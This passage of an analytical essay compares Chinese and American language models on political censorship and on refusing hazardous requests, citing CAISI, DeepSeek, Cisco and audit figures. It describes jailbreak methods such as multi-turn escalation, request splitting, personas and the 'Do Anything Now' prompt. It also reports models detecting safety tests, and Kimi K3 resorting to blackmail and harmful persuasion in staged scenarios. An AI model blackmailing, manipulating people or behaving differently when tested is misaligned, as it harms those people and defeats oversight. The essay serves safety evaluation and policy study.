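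However, defenders can get much of this benefit without public weights. Anthropic says organisations with restricted access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The two counts come from the developers, who may define a flaw differently, so comparing them doesn't show which approach works better. Restricted access probably serves large, well-connected organisations best. Open weights also reach small, unvetted teams, but they reach criminals too. Attackers can use an exploit immediately, while defenders have to write a fix and wait for people to install it.

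### Political answers

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 didn't include a political test like the one CAISI gave DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, so the assessment can't show whether GLM-5.2 holds to official positions more firmly than it refuses hazardous requests.

Frank got accurate answers from older GLM models, but these don't show how GLM-5.2 would answer, because the older models were small and Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 quite differently. CAISI was already running GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, so with little extra work it could have asked the model its existing political questions and compared the answers directly with those from DeepSeek and Kimi.

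## Open weights, outer filters and models from other countries

Testers often run Chinese models from downloaded weights but reach American ones through a company's service, where filters check inputs and outputs. Some of the wide gaps between Chinese and American models may therefore be due to differences between open and closed models rather than between countries. Tests of Chinese models with their developers' filters switched on, and of open-weight models from companies outside China, can help show how much.

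### How CAISI set up its comparison

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the Chinese models with only the refusals trained into them but left the American companies' filters on. According to an appendix, it queried Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through cloud services, with any classifiers the developers had added for particular subjects active.

CAISI chose these set-ups to match how people can get each model. The public can use Opus 4.8 only with Anthropic's filters in place, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run GLM-5.2 without filters. The comparison is therefore a fair test of which model a criminal would find easier to misuse, but a less fair test of which developer trained its model better, because an American filter may have stopped requests that the model behind it would have answered.

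| How someone uses the model | Outer filter | In CAISI's safeguard tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus or GPT through a cloud service | the developer's | yes |
| GLM-5.2 self-hosted, nothing added | none | yes |
| GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service | whatever Z.ai runs | no |
| GLM-5.2 self-hosted by a company that adds a filter | the company's | no |

CAISI itself warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

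CAISI could have measured the effect of the American filters fairly easily. It tested ability on versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards turned off. Giving those versions the malicious requests too would have shown how much of the refusing the models did themselves. CAISI also included no American open-weight model in this part of the assessment. So GLM-5.2 may have answered more biology questions than the American models because its training was weaker, because it lacked the classifiers, or both.

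### DeepSeek-R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek has published its own tests of R1 with and without the "risk control system" on its service. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If there is a match, it sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with eleven written safety standards, and V3 checks whether the answer breaks any of them. The service can then withdraw the answer.

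Most of the eleven published standards concern ordinary harms. One prohibits help with weapons, drugs, hacking and online fraud, and another requires V3 to check for jailbreaks. Political control comes mainly from a line requiring answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", though another standard forbids teaching people to get around network restrictions.

For the main test, DeepSeek wrote 560 questions in Chinese about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, and translated them into English. It then combined questions from this set with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the table shows the share it judged unsafe.

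| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Under jailbreaks, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers by a factor of 20. R1 was by far the worst model in the table when tested without the filter, but safer than any OpenAI or Anthropic model when tested with it. DeepSeek's figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies used, so the filtered R1 is the fairer comparison.

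The filter achieved this mostly by blocking answers. With jailbreaks, 87.3 percent of R1's answers ended in a refusal. On plain questions, unsafe answers fell by 16.7 percentage points but refusals rose by 21.7, so the filter must also have blocked some acceptable answers. All the questions were risky, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter blocks answers for ordinary users.

DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages. R1's safety score across them was 74.2 out of 100 without the filter and 85.9 with it, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88.3. But a safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none, so a service that refused everything would have scored 80, higher than R1 without its filter.

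The missing filter doesn't fully explain R1's weakness, though. V3 comes from the same company, is just as open and shares R1's base model. Jailbreaks got unsafe answers from V3 without a filter 36.4 percent of the time, not far above GPT-4o's rate. This again suggests that the later training that turned the base model into R1 contributed to the weakness.

On HarmBench, R1 gave safe answers to 89.3 percent of requests with the filter and only 35.0 percent without it. DeepSeek says R1 did poorly on intellectual property, such as by supplying song lyrics. That can't be the whole reason if DeepSeek used all 400 text requests, because only 100 of them concern copyright, and failing every one would account for just 25 of the 65 points that R1 lost. When DeepSeek hid R1's reasoning, the unfiltered score rose to 58.0 percent, so some of the harmful material was in the visible reasoning.

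All these figures come from DeepSeek, which built both the model and the filter. But FAR.AI's later *Security Stress Test* reports that jailbreaks of the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time through DeepSeek's official programming interface. Either DeepSeek doesn't apply a comparable filter there or the attacks got past it. In both cases, customers can't assume that paying DeepSeek for access gives them the protection shown in the table.

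### Kimi K3 on two hosts

For the Kimi K3 audit, Agarwal tested the model on Moonshot's own service, with Moonshot's filter active, and on the American hosting company Together, which ran the official weights without the filter. Agarwal reached Moonshot's service through the intermediary OpenRouter.

| Result | Moonshot: filter on, reasoning on | Together: no filter, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
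| Refused unsafe prompts | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused harmless prompts | 70% | 4.0% |
| Resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade people towards plainly harmful aims | 0% | 58% |

Moonshot's service refused about 12 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts and 66 points more of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts come from a test of innocent questions worded to sound dangerous, so the service presumably blocks far fewer everyday questions. But its filter stops 70 percent of these harmless prompts, which means it is reacting more to words than to danger. This fits the earlier finding that Moonshot's service rejected purely financial questions as "high risk".

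The filter had an even larger effect on biology questions. Agarwal gave several models a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and Moonshot's service returned empty replies to 93.1 percent of the questions classified as benign in the audit. Anthropic's filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, or 59 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Chinese service was therefore probably stricter than the American one. Comparing K3's downloaded weights with Anthropic's service would have made the American model look much more cautious.

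The two set-ups also differed in whether K3 could reason before it answered. The empty replies clearly came from the filter, but the audit can't show whether the filter or the reasoning reduced the blackmail and the harmful persuasion. Reasoning alone can have a large effect. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study of closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3 percent of the time with reasoning off and 43.5 percent with it on. Agarwal could have separated the two effects by also running K3 on Together with reasoning on.

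A strict filter on questions doesn't necessarily stop a model acting as an agent. When British and American government testers examined K3 before its weights were public, its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits.

### gpt-oss, an American model with open weights

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful control for the DeepSeek evaluation because it is an American model that people can download and run without OpenAI's filters. CAISI included it among its four US models.

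The public jailbreaking results give only a combined figure for the US models, which responded to 8 percent of the malicious requests, compared with 94 percent for R1-0528. If 8 percent is a simple average over all four US models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32 percent, which would require the other three to have refused everything. Ticong gives a range of 5 to 12 percent for the US models, so the figure for gpt-oss is probably much lower. An open-weight model can evidently resist a well-known jailbreak that worked on R1-0528 nearly every time.

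The hijacking results are weaker evidence in gpt-oss's favor, because CAISI found only that it was at least as resistant as DeepSeek's models. Much of the 12-fold gap between DeepSeek's models and the closed American ones could therefore reflect a difference between frontier models and the rest.

OpenAI is also one of the richest AI developers. Its success with one model shows that an open-weight model can be trained to refuse well, but a smaller company might not be able to afford the same work.

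### Eight open-weight models under the same attacks

In November 2025, Cisco researchers published a wider comparison, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). They attacked open-weight models from eight developers, five of them outside China.

They first tested each model with 1,024 single-prompt attacks. Then they had GPT-3.5 Turbo pursue 96 harmful aims in conversations with the models, typically of five to ten turns. It could start innocently and escalate, split a request into harmless-looking parts, adopt a persona, make the request ambiguous or rephrase it after a refusal. It also judged whether the attack had worked.

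| Model | Developer | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral (France) | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba (China) | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek (China) | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai (China) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
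| Gemma 3 1B | Google (US) | 15.3% | 25.9% |

Models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta failed most often in conversation. Neither company builds its models around the Chinese content standard, so a model can have weak hazard refusals without being trained in Beijing's political positions. The result for Meta's Llama also agrees with the test from early 2025, in which an earlier and larger Llama failed 96 percent of the time, according to ITPro.

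The conversations succeeded an average of 71.4 percent of the time against the three Chinese models and 59.9 percent against the other five. That gap means little with so few models. Of the 56 ways to pick three of these eight models, 18 would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction. On single prompts, the Chinese models' average was slightly lower, at 12.7 percent compared with 13.3 percent for the others.

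The differences within each country are much larger. GLM-4.5-Air failed on 76 single prompts, compared with 65 for gpt-oss and Phi-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In conversation, GLM-4.5-Air did better than Phi-4 and far better than Qwen or Llama. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek face the same rules on political content, so those rules can't explain the gap between them.

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to each developer's goals. Mistral said its model "does not have any moderation mechanisms", and Meta told developers they were "in the driver seat" on safety. The technical reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral don't discuss safety or security, while Z.ai tested an earlier GLM release on safety benchmarks and admitted "room for improvement" in some areas. This explanation is plausible, but a company's statements are an imperfect guide. Meta also described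 steps to make malicious retraining less likely, and its model still had the second-highest rate.

Gemma's low rate of successful attacks in conversation may come from its small size rather than careful safety training. It has only one billion parameters, against 70 billion for Llama, and a model that small may fail to follow a long exchange or contain little harmful knowledge. Single-prompt attacks worked on it more often than on Qwen. gpt-oss is therefore the best example of an open-weight model that does fairly well. It refused or deflected nearly 94 percent of single-prompt attacks, though four in ten attacks made through conversation succeeded.

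Small gaps in the conversation column deserve some caution. Cisco gives a total of 499 conversations "across all models". If they were split evenly, each model had about 62, and a rate near 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, enough to account for the difference between gpt-oss and GLM. If Cisco meant 499 for each model, that difference is probably real. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also an old model by then, and Cisco accepts that its judgements may include errors in both directions. Cisco sells the testing product it used, but that doesn't obviously favour any of the eight developers.

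### Closed models under the same kind of pressure

In May 2026, Cisco followed this with a study of 15 closed models, all from American companies. Conley and Chang used 2,006 single prompts per model and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Success rates for the multi-turn attacks varied even more widely than they had for the open-weight models.

| Closed model | Developer | Attacks over several turns |
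|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 7.9% |

Closed weights evidently don't guarantee reliable refusals. Amazon's closed-weight Nova Micro failed 64.9 percent of single-prompt tests, a higher rate than any of the eight open-weight models had in 2025.

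However, the two Cisco studies used different prompts and counted success differently. The 2025 study counted a conversation as a success if the attacker achieved the harmful aim. The 2026 study reports success rates per attack, with about five attacks in each conversation. If each attack independently had a 20 percent chance of working, at least one of five attacks would work in 67 percent of conversations (1 − 0.8⁵). The closed models could therefore look considerably worse than they do in the table if success were counted by conversation.

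Conley and Chang meant to measure the models themselves, without extra protection. This is difficult with closed models because some cloud providers have built-in filters that customers can't disable, as Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note in a post introducing Cisco's public security leaderboard. Some low rates for closed models may therefore be partly due to these filters.

Across the two studies, openness is a poor predictor of how a model responds to attack. Developers of closed models can add a filter that users can't remove. Some apparently make little use of this advantage, and OpenAI achieved much of the same protection without it.

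### What people get when they download a model

R1's scripted answers about Taiwan come from its parameters, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. DeepSeek's risk control system is separate software on the company's servers, and the downloaded model doesn't use it.

Chinese rules give developers a reason to put political control inside the model, because the national standard tests the model's unfiltered output. The standard does not require test questions on weapons or hacking, so a developer can leave more of that protection to a filter on its servers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9 percent of questions about illegal behaviour without the filter and 6.6 percent with it. A downloaded copy of R1 lacks this filter but still gives the scripted political answers.

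Tests of R1's weights therefore exaggerate the contrast between its political and hazard refusals, at least compared with the service that DeepSeek runs. Some of the contrast is real, because V3 and gpt-oss resist jailbreaks much better than R1 without any filter. Self-hosting also removes some political controls, since users no longer encounter the blocks in DeepSeek's chat service.

The explanation also fits some models better than others. Kimi K3 refused most of the unsafe prompts in Agarwal's audit even without Moonshot's filter. Moonshot has evidently trained the model to refuse hazardous requests, and those refusals come with the weights, as political refusals do.

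Anyone with the weights of an open model, Chinese or not, can remove its trained safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025).

A business that hosts R1 for its customers can add much of the filtering that the download lacks, because DeepSeek has published the instructions it gives V3 for reviewing answers. DeepSeek recommends that other companies set up a similar system, but someone who downloads the model to commit fraud has no reason to.

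## Does political control crowd out protection against hazards?

Open-weight release explains why a downloaded copy of R1 lacks DeepSeek's filter, but not why DeepSeek relied on that filter for so much of its protection against dangerous requests. According to the crowding-out argument, Chinese developers must satisfy regulators on politics, which leaves them less time, money and motivation to guard against requests about weapons and hacking.

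Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, comes close to arguing that political control crowds out protection against hazards. It describes Chinese frontier labs as generally treating safety as a "compliance obligation", and Chinese authorities as focused on information security and political content rather than catastrophic misuse. If both are true, a lab that does only what the authorities ask will put much more work into refusing questions about Tiananmen than into refusing requests for nerve agents.

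Political control crowds out protection against hazards only if the political work uses up effort that would otherwise go to hazards. In that case, relaxing the political rules should make Chinese models safer. Developers may instead neglect hazards because nobody requires them to do better. Relaxing the political rules would then change nothing, but a new rule on hazards would help.

### How political work could weaken safeguards

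Political control could crowd out protection against hazards most directly by taking up staff and money. An engineer who spends a week on questions about Xinjiang can't spend that week on jailbreaks. But the official test is fairly small. At the minimum sample sizes, the checks that people might do by hand cover 1,600 answers, which would take one person about 53 hours at two minutes each. Training also seems to take little work, since Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 censored answers to make a small model avoid nearly all questions about Taiwan. Live filters and constantly updated keyword lists presumably take more. The scarcest resource may be engineers who are good at post-training, because the same few people probably handle both kinds of refusal.

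A pass mark could lead even a well-funded company to shift effort towards politics. A manager might have one free week before launch and a model that refuses too many ordinary questions about Chinese history and is also vulnerable to a well-known jailbreak. The company has to report the history problem when it files the service, while the national standard sets no threshold for jailbreaks, so the manager will probably fix the history answers. This incentive is plausible, but it doesn't prove that political work displaces work on hazards, because without the political test the manager might have spent the week on coding benchmarks.

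Regulators also have limited attention. China's counterpart to the British and American AI institutes is CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described its main job as representing China in international discussions, and wrote that it didn't appear to be structured to test models at home. But Import AI reported in 2025 that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models for these dangers, with concerns and results similar to those of Western labs. So the expertise exists in China, but developers don't have to act on a laboratory's findings, while they do have to comply with filing requirements.

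Finally, political control could weaken hazard protection through training, if learning one kind of refusal makes a model worse at the other. The Chinese standard also limits how often a model may refuse ordinary questions, and training it to answer more of them could make it more willing to answer dangerous ones. The limited evidence doesn't favour this idea. Frank found that the internal signals for political and hazard refusals were almost unrelated in four of five models, and García-Ferrero and colleagues removed one kind of refusal from a Qwen model without losing the other. Neither study shows what the models would have learned without the political examples.

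### Turning the same machinery on weapons

Other writers think China could extend its political controls to cover weapons and cyberattacks. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government already has the tools to make companies adopt frontier safety policies, written commitments on testing and managing dangerous capabilities. It adds that such policies would fit the Communist Party's stated goals for AI. The post also criticizes DeepSeek for releasing the weights of V3.2 without documented safety testing, and says that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy.

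Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, also points to China's existing system of assessment, filing, technical standards and government oversight. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, where "Mythos" refers to Anthropic's restricted hacking model.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines Z.ai postponing the launch of a future model to evaluate it further, discovering how capable it is, and proposing a controlled release to the CAC, China's internet regulator. The CAC then announces the scheme itself. The scenario is fictional, but its opening resembles Z.ai's real two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights. In ChinaTalk's July 2026 podcast *Kimi and Xi*, the hosts were still asking whether Beijing had any mechanism to catch such a model before an open release.

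In principle, regulators could easily add a bank of weapons and hacking requests to the existing test. They could then require a model to refuse every request in a random sample of 300. A model that helped with 1 percent of such requests would pass only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

But the existing procedure uses direct requests. FAR.AI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests. At that rate, the model would pass even this strict test about 41 percent of the time (0.997³⁰⁰), although a simple jailbreak defeats its refusals. Regulators would therefore have to add attacks to the test. They would also need to cover the release of weights, since the current filing duty covers services.

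Keyword lists would also be less useful for hazardous requests, because a criminal's request to exploit a browser flaw may contain no telltale word like "Tiananmen".

### Checking the predictions

If political control displaces hazard protection, more censored models should be less protected against hazards, other things being equal. If the same mechanisms can serve both purposes, political control and hazard protection should be able to improve together.

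DeepSeek's R1-0528 is the best-known evidence against the idea that political control crowds out protection against hazards. CAISI called it both the most secure of three DeepSeek models and the most censored Chinese model it had tested by December 2025.

This is weak evidence. If censorship and security were unrelated, the same model would still rank first on both one time in three. R1-0528 was also secure only compared with the other models, and part of its reputation for security comes from hijacking tests, which don't measure whether a model refuses hazardous requests.

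R1-0528 is also an update of R1, so DeepSeek may have done more work on everything. In that case, political training could still be crowding out hazard training even as the models became more censored and more secure. Suppose a developer has 100 days for post-training and spends 40 on politics and 20 on hazards. For the next version it has 200 days and spends 100 on politics and 30 on hazards. The new model gets more of both kinds of training, but the political share rises from 40 to 50 percent while the hazard share falls from 20 to 15 percent.

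Another pair of DeepSeek models shows the opposite pattern. R1 is much more censored than V3, which shares its base model, and also much easier to jailbreak. R1's training as a reasoning model is at least as likely as its political training to have weakened its safeguards, and it would confound any comparison between the two models.

Comparing developers gives mixed results too. The table combines Frank's ratings of small models with Cisco's attacks on larger models from the same companies.

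| Developer | Answers labelled propaganda (Frank) | Successful attacks in conversation (Cisco) |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek | 78% | 79.7% |
| Alibaba | 94% | 86.2% |

The three companies rank in the order that crowding out would produce. But there are only six possible orders, so this one would come up by chance one time in six. The two columns also describe different models.

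Moonshot's Kimi K2 doesn't fit the pattern. In Frank's larger screening, it showed far less political censorship than Qwen3-8B. But TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that Kimi K2 did far worse than one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models when Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance tools, tried to jailbreak them.

| Model | Developer | Jailbreak attempts resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 100% |
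| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax (China) | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI (US) | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek (China) | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B | Alibaba (China) | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot (China) | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba (China) | 32% |

The two Alibaba models are 52 points apart, although they come from the same company and have the same regulators. MiniMax M2's perfect score also shows that a Chinese developer can do well on this kind of test. It doesn't show that M2 is secure against every attack, since Holistic AI's test was evidently much easier for DeepSeek's model than CAISI's had been for earlier DeepSeek models.

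Rankings also vary by attack. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the independent lab Neo Research got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards with "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old jailbreak that tells a model to ignore its safety training. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max resisted it. Moonshot had apparently made Kimi K2.6 more resistant than Kimi K2, at least to familiar attacks.

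### Better protection under the same political duties

Changes over time are more informative than rankings here because the main political duties on public chatbots have stayed in force. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to resist every public hijacking attack CAISI selected and to refuse most openly malicious cyber requests. Moonshot cut hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies did this without China relaxing its rules on political content.

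The two cases suggest that companies with political duties can still improve protection against hazards, though both might have done more without those duties. Moonshot's cut also took relatively little work, since leaving material out is easier than teaching a model to withstand skilled attackers. Without a political test of GLM-5.2, nobody can tell whether Z.ai strengthened both kinds of control or let one weaken.

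The improvement may not have been steady either, since Anthropic easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. But if those safeguards are weaker than GLM-5.2's, GLM-5.3's extra training on hacking is a more likely cause than political control.

There are some broader signs of progress. In May 2026, the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI headlined a report from its risk-monitoring platform "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates" (*AI Safety in China*). *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek published a risk management policy around the start of December, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. This addresses one of the complaints in the LessWrong post.

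Ma also describes MiniMax's M4, which could break published cryptographic schemes and attack the company's own infrastructure during testing. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and plans to offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. Ma writes for the *Global Times*, a state newspaper with an interest in presenting Chinese companies as responsible, and most of these measures are too new for outsiders to have tested. Still, the measures fit the extension view better than a strict trade-off.

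### Smaller safety budgets

Chinese developers could have weak safeguards because they have fewer resources, regardless of their political duties. Kyle Chan says in written testimony for a congressional hearing on China that Chinese companies, especially start-ups, have less computing power than their American rivals. He attributes this to US export controls, weaker domestic chips and far less access to capital. Several people told the Asia Society that the chip restrictions can undermine safety by leaving labs with fewer resources for testing. If so, the US government would be partly responsible for the weaknesses that its testers report.

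How persuasive this argument is depends on how much safety work costs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety's effect on the race is "too small to matter". The essay is about American companies and long-term risks from superintelligence, but if safety work is cheap, DeepSeek should be able to afford it too. Cisco's 50-request attack on R1 cost less than $50, so some testing is certainly cheap. Fixing the problems such a test finds, without making the model refuse ordinary users, will cost more.

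The richest companies don't reliably do best. The QwQ model from Alibaba, a giant e-commerce group, came last in Holistic AI's test. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed two American companies, xAI and Meta, in the same lower tier as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, well below the top three companies. The index grades policies and disclosure as well as models, so it isn't a measure of refusals. But Meta placed low even though it can afford a large safety team and doesn't have to pass China's political tests. How much a company chooses to spend on safety seems to matter more than its wealth.

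A small budget can also make crowding out worse. If a start-up has only three people for all its refusal training, a political deadline could take most of their time, whereas a large company like Alibaba could hire more people. Crowding out should therefore be strongest at the smallest companies, which researchers could check.

### Haste to release

Competition gives developers a reason to skip safety testing of every kind, because a company that delays a launch by a month to fix jailbreaks risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't wait. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of China's technology industry have begun to develop their own models.

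The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 releases from nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
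| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

*Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the same research, adds that results for 16 models came after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Results that arrive six weeks after an open-weight model's release can't affect the decision to release it. Of the nine documents available at launch, only four covered how the model behaved, and SemiAnalysis found tests of cyber or biological capabilities in three.

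These numbers cover only published results, and companies may also have tested models privately. The Chinese filing system requires a private assessment, so a model with no public results may still have gone through extensive political testing. The count also gives every release equal weight. The nine companies made 857 releases, which works out to about one new model or version every three weeks per company. A developer that tests its flagship thoroughly and then releases 20 variants without separate results would score under 5 percent.

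SemiAnalysis's sample contains only Chinese companies, so it can't show that they publish less than American ones. It also doesn't distinguish between haste and crowding out as explanations. It does establish that buyers can seldom check a Chinese model's safeguards before using it. Pressure to change this may be growing. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote in December that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry "to treat as a sideshow".

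### Distillation from American models

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models through distillation. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) since 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection.

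Distillation could produce a capable model with weak refusals. A developer that wants the skills of an American model will keep its useful answers but may discard its refusals, so the copy sees few examples of declining to help. Refusals can disappear in this way. Naseh and colleagues found almost no political censorship in the English answers of DeepSeek's own smaller models, even though DeepSeek had trained them on R1's outputs.

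This suggests another way a model could end up with strong political refusals and weak hazard refusals, without any trade-off between the two. A developer could start with a distilled model that has few refusals of either kind, then add the political ones because regulators test for them. Hazard refusals would stay weak if the developer didn't restore them too.

The same blocking might limit what a distilled model can do. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models, despite strong results on general benchmarks. It suggests that Anthropic's filters keep advanced hacking answers out of any data Moonshot could copy. If so, the gap didn't last, because Moonshot's next model was far better at hacking after more post-training. Distillation therefore can't have set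 a firm limit.

MiniMax is an exception to the explanation that distillation causes weak refusals. It is on the agencies' list, yet its M2 model matched Claude in Holistic AI's test. MiniMax either copied the refusals along with the skills or trained its own. The advisory doesn't show which, because it concerns the theft of capabilities and doesn't compare how the accused companies' models refuse.

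### Test language and the testers' interests

Comparing a model's political answers in Chinese with its hazard answers in English can make the gap between political control and hazard protection look much wider than it is in either language alone. Ying and colleagues got far more unsafe answers from R1 in English than in Chinese, while CAISI's scores for several Chinese models show more political slant in Chinese. Language doesn't explain the whole gap, because jailbreaks worked on R1 most of the time in both languages.

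Nearly all the testers, including CAISI, the security firms and state-owned China Unicom, have something to gain. Anthropic, which tests its Chinese rivals' models, has written that the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI is "among the greatest threats to a successful transition".

These interests probably affect which tests are run more than they affect the recorded answers. An American agency has little reason to test whether Mistral's model is as weak as DeepSeek's, and a Chinese state company has little reason to test answers about Tiananmen. Chinese researchers also found that R1 was easy to jailbreak, so that basic finding holds up despite this objection. The claim about crowding out is more vulnerable to it, because few sponsors have wanted the comparisons that would test the claim.

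### The evidence in Washington and Beijing

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Over seven months, they obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the foreword, the chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argue that a model would be harder to remove because people can rename it and build it into other products.

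The foreword presents political influence and weak safeguards as dangers of the same product. The chairmen write that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' priorities, and that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing". They also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. Both points could hold even if political control did not crowd out protection against hazards. The second would also apply to an American open-weight model. This complicates the committees' recommendation to "build the American alternative", given their finding that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model.

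The chairmen cite South Korea as an early warning. Attackers breached several of its largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. They say public reports describe the use of a Chinese open-source penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If so, the harm from permissive open models is already real. Stronger refusals might not have helped, though, because legitimate security teams use penetration-testing tools too, and the model may never have received an openly criminal request.

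A Chinese reply to similar American arguments appeared two months before the House report. The journal *Wenhua Zongheng* translated a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with a critical introduction, which Huxiu republished as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The editors say that claims of such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American government to suppress China. They point out that the United States has used its dominance in software as a weapon, for example by restricting services to Russia, and argue that Chinese models threaten this power.

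The editors challenge the think tank's motives but not its measurements, though they had grounds to. The report, as translated, criticises Chinese safeguards because R1 refused fewer than half as many harmful cyber requests as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. But R1 dates from January 2025, and by 2026 Kimi K2.6 was refusing every plain harmful request that Liu and colleagues gave it. The think tank also wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Working that fast could lead to errors like the one made by Japan's AI Safety Institute, which at first badly underestimated GLM-5.3 because of three software settings.

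China's government has used similar language about American proposals to slow AI development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

Some American writers would treat Chinese models more like other models. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) favours mandatory safety testing for every model, whatever its origin. The former State Department official who described CAISI's first tests of R1 in Just Security opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. Testing all models equally makes most sense if openness, budgets and haste cause the weak protection against hazards, since those aren't unique to China. Political slant would still need a separate test.

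### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would give the same models hazardous requests, harmless political requests about China, and matching political requests about other countries. Testers would score each kind by the share of requests the model fulfils, so a scripted reply would count as a failure to answer.

They would then vary three conditions:

- plain requests, and the same automated attack with the same number of attempts
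- Chinese and English
- the developer's own service, and downloaded weights without outer filters

With two kinds of request, this makes 16 combinations for each open-weight model. The controls should include open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, tested the same way. Closed American models could be tested only through their developers' services. Because some models can apparently detect safety tests, at least some requests should look like ordinary use.

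The study would need far more than 50 questions. For two rates near 50 percent, the usual formula for the number of requests in each group is

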